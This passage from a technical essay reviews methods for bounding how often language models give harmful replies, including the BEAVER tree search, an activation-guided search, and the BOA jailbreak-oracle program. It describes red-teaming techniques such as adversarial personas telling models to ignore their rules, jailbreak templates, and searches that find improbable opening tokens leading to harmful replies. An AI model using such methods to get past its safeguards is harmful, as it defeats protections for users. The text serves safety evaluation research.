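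The same obstacle affects attempts to remove harmful replies from a model exactly, which means deleting every reply that breaks a rule and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some models and some easily checked rules, no efficient model that writes token by token has the resulting distribution, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. Software can still sample from this distribution by drawing replies from the original model until one passes the check. If that model is rarely harmful, the first reply nearly always passes.

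All of these proofs concern the worst case, so they rule out only a shortcut that works for every model. Chatbots are not trained to encode logic puzzles, so the sum for a particular model and prompt may be easy to compute. For example, if one harmless reply has a probability of 0.9999999, a single forward pass is enough to prove that the harm probability is at most one in ten million.

### Models that allow exact sums

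Some simpler models have a shortcut. A hidden Markov model is always in one of a fixed number of internal states, and the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. If two beginnings lead to the same state, any given continuation has the same probability after both, so a calculation can treat them as one.

Consider a model with two states. In state A it never writes a forbidden word, and after each token it moves to state B with probability 0.01. In state B each token is a forbidden word with probability 0.1, and the model then returns to A or stays in B with equal probability. Let a(k) and b(k) be the probabilities that the next k tokens contain no forbidden word, starting from A or B. Both are 1 for k = 0, and after that

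a(k) = 0.99 × a(k − 1) + 0.01 × b(k − 1)

b(k) = 0.9 × (0.5 × a(k − 1) + 0.5 × b(k − 1))

Starting from A, three rounds give a(3) = 0.99756, so the chance of a forbidden word in the first three tokens is 0.00244. After 500 rounds the chance is 0.59. The calculation is exact and takes a fraction of a second, regardless of how many 500-token replies the model could write.

For longer patterns, such as a forbidden phrase, the calculation must track how much of the phrase has already appeared. It does this with a finite automaton, which reads one token at a time and moves between a fixed number of positions. The calculation then needs one number for each combination of model state and automaton position at each token. With 4,096 states, two positions and 500 tokens, that is about 4 million numbers.

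Beginnings can't be merged this way in a transformer, because its next-token probabilities can depend on every earlier token. Two beginnings that differ in one word may give different probabilities for what follows, so the calculation has to follow each one separately. Boyd and colleagues count the operations needed to compute the probability that a certain token appears a given number of steps ahead. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and ten steps, direct summation takes on the order of 10⁴² operations. A Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before, takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) describes probabilistic circuits, another class of models designed to make exact sums efficient, as having the same advantage over language models.

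Some researchers therefore train a hidden Markov model to imitate a language model and calculate probabilities from the imitation. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) used this method to make a language model include required words. At each step, the hidden Markov model gives the probability that the finished text will meet the requirement, and the software uses it to adjust the language model's token probabilities. The combined system's output always meets the requirement, but this doesn't show how often the original model would have met it on its own.

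How closely the hidden Markov model imitates the language model greatly affects the results. Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, used the method to enforce answer formats on school mathematics problems. An earlier system, whose hidden Markov model had learned from text that Llama-3.1-8B wrote without any prompt, got 61.6 percent of the answers right. Their own system learned from over a million replies to real instructions and got 85.2 percent. Both produced the required format every time. Deng and colleagues credit the improvement to the closer match with the language model's behaviour.

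A safety claim about the real model requires a stand-in that matches it extremely closely. The two models' harm probabilities differ by at most the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. To certify a limit of one in a million, that largest difference must be below one in a million, and it is hard to measure. A million training replies also have a 37 percent chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million behaviour for the stand-in to learn from. An exact answer about a stand-in is therefore only an estimate for the real model. Ahmed and colleagues reduce the mismatch by building a simple stand-in around a single sampled reply, where it is most accurate, and correcting the results with the real model's probabilities.

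The judge is a second obstacle. These exact sums work for rules that an automaton can check, but *TRACE Back from the Future* notes that qualities such as safety lack a simple logical definition. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) notes that even if the language model chose every token independently, a neural-network judge with no usable structure could still make the sum intractable.

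### One text, many token sequences

The probability of a given text is also a sum, taken over all the token sequences that spell it. Llama 2's software normally splits the word "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en" and "s" spell it too. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted 52 ways to split this word and more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split their paper's abstract. They proved that computing the total probability over all splits is #P-hard and that finding the most probable split is NP-hard. The one-pass calculation in the memorisation studies covers only the standard split.

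In practice this usually makes little difference. Models learn from text in its standard split, and Geh and colleagues found that this split nearly always has almost all the probability. One exception they found is the rare word "Hypnopaturist". Under the model Gemma, the standard split has only 0.04 percent of the word's probability, while another split has 99.48 percent. Non-standard splits become more common as generated text gets longer, mostly in code and in languages other than English.

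Sampling does not have this problem, because the judge receives the same text whichever tokens spell it. However, a judge that checks for forbidden tokens can miss a forbidden word that the model has spelled out in smaller pieces. Calculations that start from a list of texts leave out some probability, but their bounds still hold. Pohl and colleagues note that the total probability of any set of different splits of a text is a lower bound on the probability of that text. Leaving out splits therefore makes the lower bound on harm somewhat too low when the text is harmful, and the upper bound somewhat too high when it is harmless. A tester can tighten the bounds by adding the splits that differ from the standard one in a single token, which hold much of the remaining probability.

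## How does a partial search of the tree give bounds that are certain?

Adding up the whole generation tree is impractical for most prompts, but adding up part of it gives a lower and an upper bound on the harm probability. BEAVER, the search program by Wadhwa and colleagues, tracks both bounds and chooses which part of the tree to explore next.

### The search, one forward pass at a time

BEAVER stores what it has explored as a prefix tree, or trie, in which replies with the same beginning share a path. The ends of the paths that still need work form the frontier. Some are unfinished beginnings of replies, and others are finished replies that the judge has not yet read. The search starts with the empty reply, which has probability 1, and repeats these steps:

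1. Take the most probable item on the frontier.
2. If it is an unfinished beginning, run the model on it once and replace it with its continuations, one for each possible next token. This is called expanding it.
3. If it is a finished reply, pass it to the judge and add its probability to either the harmful total or the harmless total. This takes no forward pass.
4. Stop when no item on the frontier has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when the budget of forward passes runs out.

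The unresolved mass is the total probability of everything on the frontier. The lower bound on harm is the harmful total, and the upper bound is the harmful total plus the unresolved mass. Wadhwa and colleagues state their bounds for harmless replies, so subtracting those bounds from 1 gives the bounds on harm.

The toy model with five possible replies takes three passes. The table shows the case where the judge reads each finished reply as soon as it appears.

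| Passes | Beginning expanded | Unresolved mass | Bounds on a harmless reply | Bounds on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | the empty reply | 0.10 | 0.90 to 1 | 0 to 0.10 |
| 2 | "Well" | 0.01 | 0.9891 to 0.9991 | 0.0009 to 0.0109 |
| 3 | "Sure" | 0 | exactly 0.9941 | exactly 0.0059 |

A tester using the earlier limit of 0.02 can stop after the second pass, even though the search has not yet explored what follows "Sure".

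### Why the bounds hold at every step

At any point in the search, every possible reply is either labelled harmless, labelled harmful, or unresolved. An unresolved reply is either on the frontier itself or continues exactly one unfinished beginning there. If every reply eventually ends, which a length limit ensures, the probability of an unfinished beginning equals the total probability of the replies that continue it. The probabilities of the three groups therefore always sum to 1.

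Expanding a beginning splits its probability among its continuations, so the unresolved mass and both bounds stay the same until the judge labels a reply. A harmless label lowers the upper bound on harm by that reply's probability, and a harmful label raises the lower bound by the same amount. The interval therefore never widens, and it contains the true value whenever the search stops. This is true for any order of expansion, which affects only how much computation the search needs.

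With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each expansion would add about 150,000 items to the frontier. BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens, and fewer if a smaller number covers 99 percent of the probability. It also limits the frontier to 10,000 items and discards the least probable ones. It adds the discarded probability to a separate total that counts as unresolved, so the bounds remain sound, but further searching cannot resolve that probability.

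### What the tolerance means

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that expanding the most probable beginning first reaches any given tolerance in the fewest passes of any search that starts from the empty reply and expands one beginning per pass. A beginning is at least as probable as anything that continues it, so every such search has to expand all the beginnings with a probability above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

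A reply has only one beginning of any given length, so fewer than 1,000 beginnings of that length can have a probability above 0.001. For replies of up to 32 tokens, a search with a tolerance of 0.001 therefore takes fewer than 32,000 passes, however large the vocabulary is.

The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved item but not their sum, so it does not measure the accuracy of the result. With a tolerance of 0.001, 200 items of 0.001 each can leave 20 percent of the probability unresolved. The proof of optimality also concerns only the tolerance. Suppose the frontier contains a beginning with probability 0.6 that leads to a long reply and another with probability 0.4 that ends at the next token. Expanding the second would resolve 40 percent of the probability in one pass, but BEAVER expands the first, which may resolve nothing for many passes. There is no way to know in advance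 which beginning is about to end, so this is a limit of the theorem more than a flaw in the method.

### Judging a reply before it ends

If the start of a reply is already harmful and nothing later can change that, the search can stop exploring that branch and add its whole probability to the harmful total. This is optional in BEAVER, and it can save many passes. For example, if a forbidden word appears at the third token of a 32-token reply, the search can skip every way of writing the other 29 tokens.

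Early removal helps much more with proving danger than with proving safety. The search can count a whole branch as harmful once its beginning is harmful. But a reply that begins harmlessly may still turn harmful, so the search has to follow harmless replies to the end, including all the variations in their wording.

The shortcut is valid only for prefix-closed properties. Nazeri and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of harm and compare such harm to a robot hitting an obstacle, which no later movement can undo. According to Wadhwa and colleagues' abstract, an earlier version of BEAVER also accepted only prefix-closed properties. The current version requires prefix-closed properties only for early removal, since its judge can otherwise read finished replies.

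Whether a real judge has this property depends on the task. A rule against printing any email address from a list has it, since an address stays in the text once the model has written it. It is less clear whether rules against insecure code have it. Wadhwa and colleagues use an automated detector that looks for known bad patterns, and they assume that a violation in the first part of the code persists however the code continues. That is plausible for a call to a dangerous function, but it would fail for a rule that requires a safety check if the model writes the check a line later.

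If this assumption were wrong, the search would count some harmless replies as harmful, so the lower bound on harm could be too high and a prompt could wrongly be called dangerous. The upper bound would still hold, because it relies only on finished replies that the judge has labelled harmless.

A toxicity score is not prefix-closed, because it can fall as a reply continues, for example when a sentence quotes an insult and then condemns it. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore count a reply as toxic if the classifier scores the whole reply, or any beginning of it, at 0.5 or higher. This definition makes the property prefix-closed and the bounds sound, but the bounds apply to a broader kind of harm. They cover every reply that is toxic as a whole, along with replies that only looked toxic partway through. An upper bound under this definition therefore also holds for toxicity in finished replies,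 but a lower bound may not.

The broad definition is defensible because many chat programs display text as the model writes it, so the user sees the offensive part before any correction. However, the classifier also reads up to 32 fragments of each reply, which gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. In an earlier set of runs, Wadhwa and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8. The largest change was for Llama-3.1-8B, where the number of prompts certified as risky fell from 243 to 201 out of 318. The results are not very sensitive to the threshold, but these runs do not measure how much the broad definition adds.

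### Results for five models

The November 2026 version of the paper covers five open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and three tasks:

- In the privacy task, the prompt lists five people's names and email addresses from Enron, a former energy company whose emails are public, and then gives another name. A reply is harmful if it contains any of 3,294 Enron addresses.
- In the secure-code task, the model continues a piece of C or C++ code that stops just before a line known to be insecure. A reply is harmful if the detector finds an insecure pattern.
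- In the toxicity task, the model completes a sentence chosen because it tends to provoke toxic text.

For each task, Wadhwa and colleagues combined 32 or 50 such requests with adversarial instructions, like personas that tell the model to ignore its rules, and drew 300 prompts from the combinations. They limited replies to 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others. The budget per prompt was 500 passes for privacy and 2,500 for the other tasks, with tolerances of 0.01 and 0.001 respectively. All the main results are for temperature 1.

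The program labels a prompt risky if it proves that the harm probability is above 10 percent, safe if it proves that the probability is at most 10 percent, and open if it can prove neither. The table shows the share of prompts labeled risky.

| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 34% | 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48% | 39% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54% | 40% | 87% |
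| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52% | 32% | 31% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 52% | 93% |

The models' results differ clearly on toxicity but hardly on privacy. We can infer little about one task from a good result on another. For example, Qwen3-4B did best on toxicity but was only slightly better than Gemma-3-12B on secure code. These rates come from requests selected to cause trouble, so they do not describe ordinary use. The privacy figures may also overstate memorisation, because a model can sometimes guess an address from the pattern of the five examples.

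The search left many prompts undecided, including between 120 and 161 of the 300 secure-code prompts for each model. The average number of passes was 19 for privacy, 538 for toxicity and 1,139 for secure code. A secure-code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes with 32 prompts running at once, so all 300 in a task took less than 25 minutes. On toxicity, the classifier took 73 percent of the time because it had to read every new beginning.

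Repeating the search with identical settings changed the verdict on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute this to small variations in the probabilities that the serving software returns. The bounds are certain given those probabilities, but the verdict on a prompt very close to the 10 percent limit can change between runs.

### Was the comparison with sampling fair?

Wadhwa and colleagues compare BEAVER with a baseline program that samples complete replies under the same budget. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the baseline, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 281 and the baseline 52. On secure code, BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many, and on the short privacy replies the two programs' verdicts were nearly the same.

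The baseline samples replies, looks up the probability of each distinct one, and adds it to the harmful or harmless total, as BEAVER does. It ignores repeats and never counts what fraction of the replies were harmful. The resulting bounds are sound but very loose for long replies, because any single 32-token reply is so improbable. On toxicity with Gemma-3-12B, the baseline proved an average harm probability of only 4.6 percent, while BEAVER proved 68 percent. The baseline stops once it has proved 10 percent, which lowers its average a little, but it failed to settle 248 of the 300 prompts.

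Wadhwa and colleagues describe this baseline as what sampling-based evaluation provides. Most testers who sample would instead count the harmful replies and compute a confidence bound, which gives a much tighter bound from the same number of passes. With 2,500 passes, a tester can sample 78 replies of 32 tokens. If 13 of the 78 are harmful, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound puts the harm probability above 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. If 53 are harmful, about the 68 percent that BEAVER proved on average for Gemma-3-12B, the lower bound is about 58 percent.

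Most prompts like that would not need the full budget. Ten replies take at most 320 passes, and if four of them are harmful, the lower bound on the probability of harm is 15 percent. When the true probability is 68 percent, ten replies have a 98 percent chance of including at least four harmful ones. BEAVER used an average of 595 passes per prompt on this task, so ordinary sampling would probably have identified most of these risky prompts with fewer passes.

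The baseline could also give tighter bounds and still be sound. When a sampled reply turns toxic at the tenth token, the baseline counts only the probability of that one finished reply. It could instead count the probability of the first ten tokens, which covers every continuation and is just as sound on this task. Part of BEAVER's advantage comes from removing prefixes as soon as they break the rule, which a sampling program could do too.

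In return, BEAVER has no sampling error. If 300 prompts all had a harm probability just under 10 percent, the 13-in-78 test would wrongly flag about 14 as risky, and BEAVER would flag none. A tester who samples can easily reduce this error, though, by requiring 18 harmful replies instead of 13. That lowers the error rate from 4.5 percent to less than 0.1 percent per prompt, and the test would still flag prompts with a harm probability of 68 percent almost every time.

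Wadhwa and colleagues also argue that sampling can miss improbable harmful replies. This is true when harm is very rare, but their experiment does not test this case. If the probability of harm is above 10 percent, the chance that 78 random replies are all harmless is less than 0.03 percent. BEAVER does not examine anything less probable than its tolerance, so it is not designed to look for rare replies either.

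The search has an advantage over sampling when a few short replies hold most of the probability. On the privacy task, BEAVER needed 15 to 26 passes per prompt, depending on the model, and the average gap between its bounds was at most 0.043. Sampling takes about 2,000 replies to give a 95 percent confidence interval that narrow when about half the replies are harmful. An earlier experiment gave a similar result for short mathematical expressions. After about 25 passes per prompt, BEAVER bounded Qwen3-4B's average probability of a correct answer between 0.343 and 0.356.

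### Why these runs cannot certify that harm is rare

The upper bound on harm cannot be lower than the unresolved mass, even if the search has found no harmful reply. This makes safety claims much harder to support than the results on risky prompts suggest. For Qwen3-4B, the average unresolved mass at the end of the search was about 25 percent on secure code and 22 percent on toxicity.

Discarded probability also limits how low the upper bound can go. In the November 2026 runs it averaged 0.15 percent for privacy, 1.8 percent for toxicity and 2.4 percent for secure code. In earlier, faster runs, at 9 to 19 seconds per prompt, it averaged between 2 and 8 percent. The average upper bound could not have dropped below these figures even if the search had resolved everything else and found only harmless replies. A tester who wants a lower bound on the model's danger can ignore the discarded probability,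 but one who wants to certify a limit of one in a million would have to discard almost nothing.

The problem is serious when the model refuses. In a separate experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled hidden reasoning texts from two models that reason before they answer, then ran BEAVER on the answer that followed each text. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on the toxicity task, 301 of the reasoning texts ended with a decision to refuse. The search certified 9 of the resulting answers as risky and only one as safe, which left 291 open. The model can phrase a refusal in so many ways that each version has a probability below the tolerance, and the search does not get far enough to add them up.

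Sampling handles this case easily because the number of ways to refuse doesn't affect the count. If 29 random replies are all harmless, the harm probability is below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. For replies of 32 tokens, this takes at most 928 passes, compared with the 2,500 BEAVER can use for each answer.

A longer search narrows the bounds slowly. Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on Qwen3-4B with a budget large enough to reach three tolerances on every prompt:

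| Tolerance | Passes, secure code | Unresolved, secure code | Passes, toxicity | Unresolved, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 39% | 82 | 27% |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 25% | 561 | 22% |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 15% | 4,068 | 18% |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance took five to seven times as many passes. On secure code, it reduced the unresolved mass by more than a third, which raised the number of prompts certified as safe from 24 to 93. On toxicity, it reduced the unresolved mass by only about a fifth. If the secure-code trend continued, reaching an unresolved mass of one in a million would take more than 10²¹ passes. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but sampling needs only about 96 million passes for a confidence bound at that level, enough to generate 3 million replies of 32 tokens, provided all of them are harmless.

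### How the costs change with reply length

The number of passes grows in proportion to the length of the replies for sampling, but exponentially for searching. The table shows this for the artificial model from the discussion of exact sums, which has two options for each token. It compares the passes each method needs to put an upper bound of one in a million on the probability of harm, if all the replies examined are harmless.

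| Reply length | Search, sound bound | Sampling, 95% confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | at most 65,535 | 48 million |
| 32 tokens | more than 500 million | 96 million |
| 500 tokens | more than 10⁷⁵ | 1.5 billion |

At 16 tokens, the algorithm can search the whole tree and compute the harm probability exactly, using less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needs. At 32 tokens, it has to examine the 1.1 billion replies counted earlier, and each pass can finish at most two of them. Somewhere between these lengths, sampling starts to need less computation than the search, although its bound still has a 5 percent error rate.

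Real models may be more or less predictable than this one. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured predictability with a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. A model with a branching factor of B has effectively about Bᴺ different replies of N tokens. They compared models before and after alignment tuning, the training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Tuning divided the branching factor by two to five overall, and in some cases reduced it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the reply. The branching factor also usually fell as the reply went on.

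Lower branching greatly helps the search for short replies. With a constant branching factor of 1.2, there are effectively about 340 replies of 32 tokens, 83 million of 100 tokens and 4 × 10³⁹ of 500 tokens. Even with a factor of 1.05, there are 39 billion replies of 500 tokens, more than the 1.5 billion passes that sampling takes.

As with the artificial model, these counts are too low for a safety certificate, which must account for nearly all the probability. Yang and colleagues also removed the least likely tokens at each step, up to 10 percent of the probability, before calculating the branching factor. That is reasonable for studying typical text, but a rare harmful reply may begin with one of the removed tokens.

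## Can a directed search find harmful replies too rare to sample?

When a model usually refuses, BEAVER uses most of its forward passes on harmless replies, because they have most of the probability. A tester who wants only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply can skip them and search the branches that look dangerous, however improbable.

A directed search can use any rule to decide where to look, because the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds add up to a valid lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. With a bad rule, the search finds fewer harmful replies, so the bound is weaker but still valid.

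The program must remove each branch after counting it. Otherwise, it could count a harmful beginning and later a longer reply that continues it. This would count the same probability twice, and the bound might be too high.

### A search guided by the model's activations

Nazeri and colleagues choose branches using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Earlier research suggests that traits such as harmfulness correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. For each prompt, their method works as follows:

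1. An unrestricted language model writes 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies.
2. The tested model reads both sets, and the program averages its activations over each set. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the harm direction.
3. Starting from the empty reply, the program takes the beginning with the highest score, runs the model on it and creates a branch for each of the 10 or 20 most probable next tokens.
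4. The judge reads each new beginning. If it is harmful, the program adds its probability to the lower bound and removes the branch. Otherwise the program gives it a score and keeps it.
5. When half the budget is gone, the program stops branching. It extends the best-scoring beginnings with the most probable next token until they turn harmful or reach 128 tokens.

The published pseudocode for the last step does not remove a reply after counting it, so anyone who reimplements the method needs to add this. The score in steps 3 to 5 is

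score = (b / length + similarity) × probability

The similarity compares the activations with the harm direction at each layer and adds up the results. Each layer contributes between −1 (opposite directions) and 1 (the same direction). The constant b gives short beginnings a chance even if their similarity is negative.

In the toy model, "Well" has probability 0.09 and "Sure" has 0.01. If the bracket is 2 for "Well" and 20 for "Sure", the scores are 0.18 and 0.20, so this search expands "Sure" first. This is the better choice because "Sure" leads to about 85 percent of the harm. BEAVER would expand "Well" first because it uses only probability.

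When the bracket in the formula is negative, a lower probability raises the score by bringing it closer to zero. This can waste passes, but the bound still holds.

### Lower bounds at temperature 1

Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments on three open models, giving the search and plain sampling a budget of 1,000 tokens each. The table shows the results at temperature 1, with only the 20 most probable tokens allowed at each step.

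| Model and topic of the request | Lower bound from the search | Harmful share of random replies | 95% interval from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | none | 0 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | none | 0 to 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Wi-Fi hacking | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | none | 0 to 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, bank robbery | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | none | 0 to 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explosives | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | none | 0 to 0.07 |
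| Llama 3.1 8B, bank robbery | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5% | 0.0006 to 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wi-Fi hacking | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10% | 0.027 to 0.24 |

In the first five experiments, the search proved that harmful replies were possible, while sampling found none. In one case, the search found a meaningless opening token that was very improbable but consistently among the ten most likely. After this token, the model wrote harmful replies. Nazeri and colleagues argue that plain sampling could not feasibly have revealed this.

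The true harm probability could be anywhere between the two methods' bounds. For Llama 3.2 3B and explosives, the upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower one. The lower bounds also depend heavily on how the search goes. When Llama 3.1 8B could choose among only 10 tokens instead of 20, its lower bound for explosives fell from 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

These experiments do not show that harm was too rare to sample. In the first five, the budget covered only about 11 to 69 random replies per prompt, and if 1 percent of replies are harmful, even 69 samples have a 50 percent chance of including none of them. Angell and colleagues found that repeated sampling at temperature 1 eventually produces a harmful reply to many requests that look safe at first. The replies that the search found were far too improbable to sample, but other harmful replies to the same prompts may have been probable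 enough.

In the last row of the table, sampling put the harm probability at 2.7 percent or more, while the search proved a lower bound about 50 trillion times smaller. The replies' length probably explains the gap. A 50-token reply whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, so finding a few such replies adds almost nothing to the bound, even if one reply in ten is harmful.

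The comparison also favours the search by undercounting its computation. Scoring a new beginning takes a forward pass to get the model's activations, and one expansion can create 20 beginnings, but the published algorithm counts only one pass per expansion. With the same amount of computation, sampling could have drawn roughly ten times as many replies. The count also leaves out the 128 example replies.

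In five of the seven experiments, the judge was a list of three terms, so a hit is not always a dangerous reply. One term for the Wi-Fi requests is the name of a general-purpose networking package. One bank robbery experiment used a longer list that included ordinary words such as "fire", and a refusal containing such a word would count as harmful.

### The jailbreak oracle problem

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, ask whether any single harmful reply is likely enough to matter. They call this the jailbreak oracle problem. Given a model, a prompt, decoding settings, a judge and a threshold τ, the task is to determine whether there is a reply r that the judge labels harmful and for which

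P(r | prompt) ≥ τ(length of r)

Searching for a harmful reply is easy with greedy decoding, which produces only one reply, but can be very hard with random sampling. Pachet and Roy prove that deciding whether any reply of a given length reaches a given probability is NP-complete, even without a judge to assess whether the reply is harmful. Anyone can quickly check a proposed reply by multiplying its token probabilities, but no known method always finds one efficiently. Showing that no such reply exists requires ruling out every possible reply of that length.

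The threshold depends on length because longer replies are less probable. If every token has probability 0.9, a 20-token reply has probability 0.12 and a 200-token reply has 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A fixed threshold of one in a million would exclude the longer reply even though its wording is just as predictable. Lin and colleagues therefore use

τ(n) = ε × Lₙ

where Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens of a random reply. They estimate it from the model's replies to harmless requests. The tester chooses ε, which sets how much less probable than this average a harmful reply may be.

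In most experiments, ε is 10⁻⁴. It sets the threshold relative to the probability of one exact text, so it is misleading for Lin and colleagues to say that this value corresponds to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 replies. In the artificial model with two options per token (probabilities 0.89 and 0.11), L₁₀₀ is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the threshold for 100 tokens is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A reply exactly at the threshold would appear about once in 29 trillion draws.

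### How well does the oracle search work?

Lin and colleagues' program, BOA, first draws ten random replies. If none qualifies, it searches the tree. It writes several trial continuations of each beginning, has a grading model score them, and explores the beginnings with the best average scores first. BOA includes improbable early tokens in the trials because the most probable ones usually lead to a refusal. The search ends when it finds a qualifying reply, when nothing above the threshold remains, or after ten minutes.

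The researchers gave 128 harmful requests to eight models, using each model's default decoding settings. The table shows the share of requests for which each method found a harmful reply. Plain sampling processed as many tokens as BOA.

| Model | Plain sampling | BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
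| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |

The search helped most with Llama 3.1 8B, where the number of requests rose from 15 to 31, and Qwen 3, where it rose from 18 to 27. It added only three to five requests for each of the other six models. The improvement of about 80 percent that the paper reports for Llama 2 is a rise from only five requests to nine.

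Many of the replies weren't especially improbable. For Llama 3.1 8B, BOA succeeded on 31.3 percent of requests with ε set to 10⁻⁸, and still succeeded on 12.5 percent with ε set to 1, which requires a harmful reply to be at least as probable as the average for its length. BOA also found harmful replies to prompts that had seemed to fail as jailbreaks. Of the prompts that an automated attack had written for Qwen 3, 13 percent produced a harmful greedy reply, but BOA found a harmful reply for 47 percent.

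The search ran out of time without an answer on 41 percent of requests for Llama 3.1 70B and 70 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. With the 8B model, it finished without finding a harmful reply on only eight of the 128 requests. Lin and colleagues describe BOA as a tool for finding failures, not for verifying safety.

Even a search that finishes can miss a qualifying reply. BOA drops a beginning as soon as its probability falls below the threshold for its current length, but the threshold for the finished reply is much lower. For example, a 100-token reply might have three opening tokens with probability 0.01 each and 97 more with probability 0.9 each. Its probability would be about 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹, well above the threshold of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the example above. But the first three tokens together have probability 10⁻⁶, below the threshold of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ at that length, so BOA would drop this branch.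 Nazeri and colleagues' search uncovered the same pattern of an improbable opening followed by predictable text.

### One likely reply or many unlikely ones

A model can pass the oracle's test and still be harmful much of the time, because the test concerns one reply and the harm probability is a sum over all of them. Suppose the threshold is 10⁻¹⁰ and two prompts have these harmful replies:

| Prompt | Number of harmful replies | Probability of each | Harm probability | Above the threshold? |
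|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | yes |
| B | 10¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.1 | no |

The oracle flags prompt A and passes prompt B, although B is 100,000 times as likely to produce harm. BOA's first phase can fail in the same way. If one of its ten random replies is harmful but that exact text is too improbable, the program doesn't count it and keeps searching.

An upper bound on the probability of the most likely harmful reply is almost useless for bounding the total probability of all harmful replies. If the model chooses among 10 tokens at each step, it can produce up to 10²⁰ replies of 20 tokens. Even if no harmful reply has a probability above 10⁻¹⁰, multiplying these numbers gives an upper bound of 10¹⁰ on the total, which doesn't help because a probability can never exceed 1.

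The probability of the likeliest harmful reply is close to the total probability of all harmful replies when there are few ways to word the harm. In the toy model, the two are 0.005 and 0.0059. For open-ended requests, the total can be many orders of magnitude larger.

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of harmful replies over a small tree instead of looking for a single reply. In their main set-up, the tree follows at most the two most probable tokens at each of eight steps, so it has no more than 256 endings. A language model then judges each ending. They tested four models on 100 harmful requests, and every greedy reply was harmless, but the probability of harmful replies in the trees still ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

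These sums leave out any harm on the discarded branches. Eight tokens are also too few for detailed instructions, so the judge is probably mainly detecting whether the model has begun to comply. To check whether the sums predict harm, Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 of the requests with 18 jailbreak templates, drew 100 random replies to each combination, and had a different judge label them. The rank correlation between the sums and the share of harmful replies was 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the model. For each request, the template with the highest sum produced harmful replies 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as a template picked at random.

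The sums therefore help decide which prompts to test further, but they mostly reveal harm that greedy decoding misses, not harm too rare to sample. If the harm probability is 0.211, for example, sampling 13 replies gives a 95 percent chance of finding a harmful one.

### When does a bound of 10⁻¹⁴ matter?

The bound for Phi-4 was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If people sent that exact request a million times a day, the expected number of harmful replies would depend on the true harm probability as follows:

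| Harm probability | Expected harmful replies |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | one in about 90,000 years |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | about three a week |
| 0.01 | 10,000 a day |
| 0.28 | 280,000 a day |

The search and sampling results for Phi-4 are compatible with every row. If the first row were correct, the risk to ordinary users would be negligible. Even if all of ChatGPT's traffic in June 2025, about 2.6 billion messages a day, had been this one request, a harmful reply would have appeared about once in 34 years. But a lower bound cannot show that the first row is correct. A bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷, like the one for Llama 3.2 3B, is more informative because it rules out a negligible rate for a request made that often.

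A bound of 10⁻¹⁴ does matter if a developer has claimed that a certain output is impossible, because even a very improbable counterexample refutes that claim. Nazeri and colleagues also suggest using the harmful replies to train the model further.

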